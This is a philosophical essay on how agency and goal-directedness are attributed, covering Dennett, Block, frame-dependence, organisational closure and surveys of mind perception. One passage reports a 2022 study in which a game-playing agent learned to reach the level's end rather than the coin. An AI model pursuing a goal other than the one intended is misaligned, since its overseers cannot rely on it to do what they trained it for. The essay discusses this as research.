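The passage of *True Believers* in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* answers an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians could predict everything that happens on Wall Street from the movements of subatomic particles, without ever mentioning a belief or a desire. If usefulness is all that justifies the intentional stance, people are believers to one another but not to the Martians, so whether somebody has beliefs depends on how good the observer is at physics.

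Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict how his fingers will move on the phone and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But he could have dialled with the other hand or used other words, or a colleague could have made the call, and the market would have responded in the same way. Each of these would have been an order for 500 shares, and a Martian who doesn't see this doesn't know which details matter.

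Dennett also imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and a human, who both listen as Mrs Gardner answers her phone. The caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating many details, such as how the driver will brake five miles away to avoid a collision. The Martian cannot understand how the human succeeded without these calculations.

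This reply works less well against a Martian who also calculates what would have happened if the broker had moved differently. Such a Martian could discover that a vast range of movements leads to the same trade. It would then have found the pattern Dennett was talking about, even if it used another name. The pattern exists even if the Martian is skilled enough at physics to make predictions without it.

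### What makes a pattern real

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposed a test. A pattern exists in some data if there is a way of describing the data that is shorter than listing them item by item, whether or not anyone ever finds it. His example is a picture of 900 dots in ten rows, where each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, except that random noise has changed some of them. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. The alternative is to state the rule, which takes few bits, and then specify the exceptions. With the most economical code, the exceptions take roughly this much:

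| Share of dots that break the rule | Bits needed to specify them |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 73 |
| 10 percent | 422 |
| 25 percent | 730 |
| 50 percent | 900 |

At 50 percent, the rule saves nothing. Dennett concluded that the pattern has then gone, even though the same program printed the picture.

He applied this to agents using the Game of Life, the grid of cells in which gliders travel and collide. Somebody could in principle arrange trillions of cells into a computer that plays chess. Anyone could then predict it perfectly, as the Martians could, by applying the single rule that determines every cell's next state. But someone who recognises the chess player can work out its likely next move in their head, without following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. They take a small risk of being wrong, since the program may play badly or stray cells may drift in and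 break it.

The test excludes some attributions, such as the lectern's wish to stay where it is. Astrologers see elaborate patterns in people's lives, but Dennett pointed out that nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns, although some people have by selling them. For an attribution of agency to be correct, mentioning goals must make the description shorter. The striped picture has a short description that doesn't involve goals, and mentioning goals hardly shortens the description of a thermostat.

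### Two interpretations of one person

One set of data can contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagined two people, Brown and Jones, who each interpret Ella's beliefs and desires. Both predict her behaviour far better than chance, but they sometimes disagree, even about whether she will kill herself. Each treats the failures of their own interpretation as noise. If these failures have no pattern that would help either of them improve, Dennett thought, no deeper fact makes one interpretation the true account of what Ella believes.

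The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to temperature scales, which give different numbers for the same weather. Dennett called the analogy flawed because converting from Fahrenheit to Celsius never changes what anyone should expect, whereas Brown and Jones would place different bets.

This freedom has a limit. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* describes a technique for building the smallest model that predicts a signal as well as possible, and in 2001 Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield proved that this model is unique. Brown and Jones therefore can't both have it. Neither is likely to, because people give up some accuracy for ease. Jones might earn more than Brown with a cruder interpretation, because he can place more bets in the same time. Some interpretations are simply wrong. Dennett's example is someone who keeps adding excuses to defend an interpretation,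 such as that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil.

### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first making certain choices, which they call a reference frame. They start from a definition by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and his co-authors. The argument runs as follows:

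1. A system has agency if it is an individual with a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to that goal.
2. The boundary depends on a choice. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which an observer can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
3. The source of action depends on a choice of variables. A bird flaps its own wings, while a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over is not the source of its fall. But the causal test of Kenton and colleagues can find an agent with one set of variables and none with another.
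4. Having a goal depends on a standard for which goals are meaningful. A broken thermostat whose output always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as wanting 20 degrees, and a rock as wanting to roll downhill.
5. Adaptivity depends on which changes count. A policy that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, and fixed if only a change in the policy itself does.
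6. So whether a system has agency depends on a frame.

Earlier examples support the middle premises. The two heat pumps, for instance, count as one unit or two depending on the criterion. Abel and colleagues also expect their conclusion to hold under a different definition of agency, which seems likely if that definition mentions goals.

The last step follows if it means that an observer needs a frame to reach a verdict, but not if it means that the verdict changes from frame to frame. Whether something is moving north depends on the frame, and so does whether it is moving south, but nothing moves both north and south at once in any frame. Similarly, a rock might fail at least one of the four conditions in every frame that anyone could defend. Abel and colleagues present their argument as philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work.

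They also make the stronger claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary. But they leave open how to choose a frame, and suggest that an observer might choose the one that predicts or explains the most. The choice is not arbitrary if that criterion can rank frames.

### How far the comparison with velocity goes

A passenger walks toward the front of a train at 5 kilometres an hour while the train travels at 100. The passenger's velocity is 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. Velocity is always relative to a frame, but once the frame is fixed, it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Adding 100 converts the first figure into the second, and observers using either frame agree on whether the passenger reaches the dining car.

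Once the observer has chosen the variables, there is a fact about whether the mouse on the ice adapts. The loop gain of a heat pump is the same wherever the observer draws the boundary, just as both observers agree about the dining car. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) makes its measures of agency relative to what counts as outside the system, which states the observer groups together and how far ahead the observer looks. It compares systems only when these choices match, and denies that the result is an arbitrary effect of the observer.

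No general formula takes a system's goal-directedness in one frame, or set of variables, and gives its goal-directedness in another. Some frames also contain more information than others. Someone who knows about both the actor and the critic can work out that together they seek reward, but knowing only that the whole seeks reward isn't enough to work out that it has two parts. By contrast, the speeds measured from the train and from the ground differ by a known amount, and neither description is richer. The comparison with velocity therefore shows that something can depend on a choice without being arbitrary, but it makes agency look simpler than it is. Observers of agency have to argue about which frame to use, and they can use evidence to do so, since one frame may correctly predict the effects of interference that another gets wrong.

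The comparison also helps answer an objection in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, that frame-dependence would make agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. This doesn't follow, because the train's velocity relative to the ground is an objective fact about the train and the ground. The objection is fair against the word "arbitrary", but the paper's own classes also depend on which quantities the observer counts as memory. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) looks for a mechanism by which a system starts its own actions, for the similar reason that what outside observers find may vary with how much agency they assume.

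Some scepticism about measuring goal-directedness also comes from the difficulty of specifying goals. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and whether it would still want the cheese if it could eat it only tomorrow. They see no general way to tell a goal from a slightly more specific one, since an observer can always add another condition. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits a system.

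An observer can test many of these distinctions, for example by swapping the cheese for cream cheese, but can't test them all. That limits how precisely anyone can state the mouse's goal. A broader statement can still be true, just as a chemist can correctly say that salt dissolves in water without having tried every temperature. How well a given model fits a given mouse is also a fact that observers can check. A more practical difficulty arises when two mice compete. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to guess whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations for such cases quickly become unmanageable.

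### A machine that looks up its answers

Some philosophers grant that behaviour can contain real patterns but deny that behaviour is enough. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a doctrine he called psychologism, which holds that behaviour is intelligent only if the right kind of information processing produces it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every possible situation even though only one of them was intelligent.

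Block supported this with an imaginary machine for typed conversation. Its programmers list everything a person could type first and write one sensible reply to each. They then do the same for everything the person could type next, and continue until they have covered an hour of conversation. The machine looks up the conversation so far in the resulting table and prints the next reply. If the person could choose from a million sentences at each turn, ten turns would require 10^60 entries, far more than there are atoms in the Earth, but for Block's purposes the machine only had to be conceivable. He held that it would have no intelligence of its own, since all the intelligence in its replies would be that of the programmers.

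Block's machine is a better argument than the general point that behaviour can mislead. The paper on the information-processing hierarchy gives the example of an excellent poker player who loses through bad luck. An observer could discover that player's skill by watching more hands, whereas no question asked within the hour would expose Block's machine.

Dennett's test gives a different result, because someone who treats the machine as a sensible person can describe its replies far more briefly than the table does. The pattern is real, but an observer has to include the programmers to explain why it is there, as with the thermostat and its designers. Block's example is therefore convincing about where the intelligence lies. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the machine behaves as if it were an agent, because that claim implies nothing about how the machine works. Even so, the machine,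 unlike a person, can't continue the conversation once the hour is up.

### Whose goal it is

On the organisational view, a bacterium has goals of its own because its continued existence depends on what it does. If it can't find sugar, it soon becomes unable to rebuild the proteins it uses to sense sugar and swim toward it. A thermostat isn't harmed if the room freezes, so on this view it only serves the goals of whoever set the dial.

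López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) defend a recent version in *A Matter of Time*. They point out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave in stable ways, so stability alone doesn't show where the standard of success comes from. A designer chooses the thermostat's sensor, heater and target. An organism makes and repairs the parts it uses to sense and act, and those parts help keep it going. López-Díaz and Gershenson call this arrangement organisational closure. Because the parts decay, the organism has to keep replacing them. Some events help it do this and others destroy it, so it has a standard of success that no observer had to supply.

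For agency, they also require that the system change how it deals with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen, using an internal organisation that it produces and maintains itself. A virus outside its host doesn't qualify. An artificial system could qualify if it rebuilt itself in a comparable way, because the definition doesn't depend on what the system is made of.

This is a good answer to the question of whose goal a system is pursuing. It also fits a difference that observers can test, since a cell can repair its membrane but a thermostat can't repair its wires. It is worse at identifying the goal. A Pacific salmon swims upstream, spawns and dies, which doesn't maintain the salmon. A defender of the view could say that the lineage maintains itself, but that moves the system's boundary from the individual to the lineage. López-Díaz and Gershenson also accept that a part's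 causal role can change with the scale of the description. Their view leaves the observer with fewer choices, but still some, and they describe their proposed measurements as preliminary.

### Prediction in new conditions

A short description can be reliable in familiar conditions and then fail in new ones. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level, so the short descriptions "it wants the coin" and "it wants to reach the right-hand end" predicted the program's behaviour equally well. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the program often ran past it to the end.

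An observer could have separated these goals earlier by moving the coin, but nobody can try every change. Knowing the mechanism can help to predict the effects of changes that haven't been tried. Dennett described two programs that print striped pictures. One prints the stripes and then adds noise. The other scatters black dots around five centres, then repeatedly picks three neighbouring dots and gives all three the majority colour, which gradually sharpens the edges. He argued that it can be rational to describe both pictures just as stripes, even with good evidence about which program produced them. That is reasonable for someone betting on the next dot, but predicting what will happen after a fault in the program requires knowing which program it is.

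Dennett accepted that when predictions conflict, those from the physical stance take precedence over those from the design stance, which take precedence over those from the intentional stance. But predictions from the physical stance usually require an impractical amount of calculation and apply to fewer systems.

Theriault and Young retell a case in which ignoring this order may have hurt the observer. In the first game of his 1997 match against IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov saw it make a bizarre rook move and resign soon afterwards. He was reportedly shaken, because the move seemed to be either a trick or a sign of enormous foresight, and later in the match he accused IBM of letting a grandmaster help. The move was random, caused by a bug that the engineers fixed before the next game. Theriault and Young suggest that Kasparov had switched from the design stance to the intentional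 stance. Someone who knew about the bug would have expected more such moves until it was fixed and none afterwards.

An observer who looks inside a system still has to interpret what is there. Xu and Rivera, whose method Rajcic and Søgaard discuss, trained classifiers to recognise goal-directedness from a network's internal activity. Their examples were networks trained with sparse or dense feedback, and they assumed that sparse feedback goes with goal-directedness. The classifier depends on that assumption, and it has the same trouble distinguishing a goal from a slightly more specific one. Internal evidence is more informative when a researcher can alter an internal state and predict how behaviour will change, as with the network that represented an Othello board. An observer who finds such a state has reason to expect the pattern to continue while the state keeps its role, and can check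 whether a new situation disturbs it.

### Agency and experience

None of the tests for agency measures feeling. If one chess computer dreaded losing and another felt nothing, but both ran the same program, they would make the same moves. A successful goal-based description of a system therefore doesn't show whether the system has any experience. Feeling can also occur without behaviour, since a patient who wakes during surgery under a paralysing drug may feel a great deal but be unable to move.

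People seem to make this distinction themselves. Theriault and Young describe a proposal by Philip Robbins and Anthony Jack that people take a "phenomenological stance", separate from the intentional stance, toward things to which they attribute feelings. For example, a player may attribute plans to a chess computer and still have no qualms about taking it apart to build something else.

In 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked more than 2,000 people online to compare the mental capacities of 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a robot and God. Two dimensions accounted for nearly all the variation in the ratings. The researchers called them Experience (capacities such as hunger, fear and pain) and Agency (capacities such as self-control, memory and planning). People attributed much Experience and little Agency to the baby, the reverse to God, and some Agency but almost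 no Experience to the robot. These ratings measure what people attribute, so they are not evidence that a robot lacks feelings.

Gray and her colleagues also related the two dimensions to moral judgements, linking agency to responsibility and experience to having rights. According to Theriault and Young, Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery argued in 2012 that attributions of both matter when people decide whether something has moral standing.

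Later studies disagree about the number of dimensions. The earlier study used averages for only 13 characters, so a few unusual ones, such as God, can strongly affect the result. Kara Weisman, Carol Dweck and Ellen Markman (2017) asked people to rate characters such as a beetle and a robot on 40 capacities. They found three groups: bodily sensations such as hunger and pain, social emotions such as pride and guilt, and abilities such as seeing and remembering. Bertram Malle (2019) also found three main dimensions but divided the capacities differently. The number evidently depends on which characters and capacities researchers include, though all three studies put feeling pain and remembering on different dimensions.
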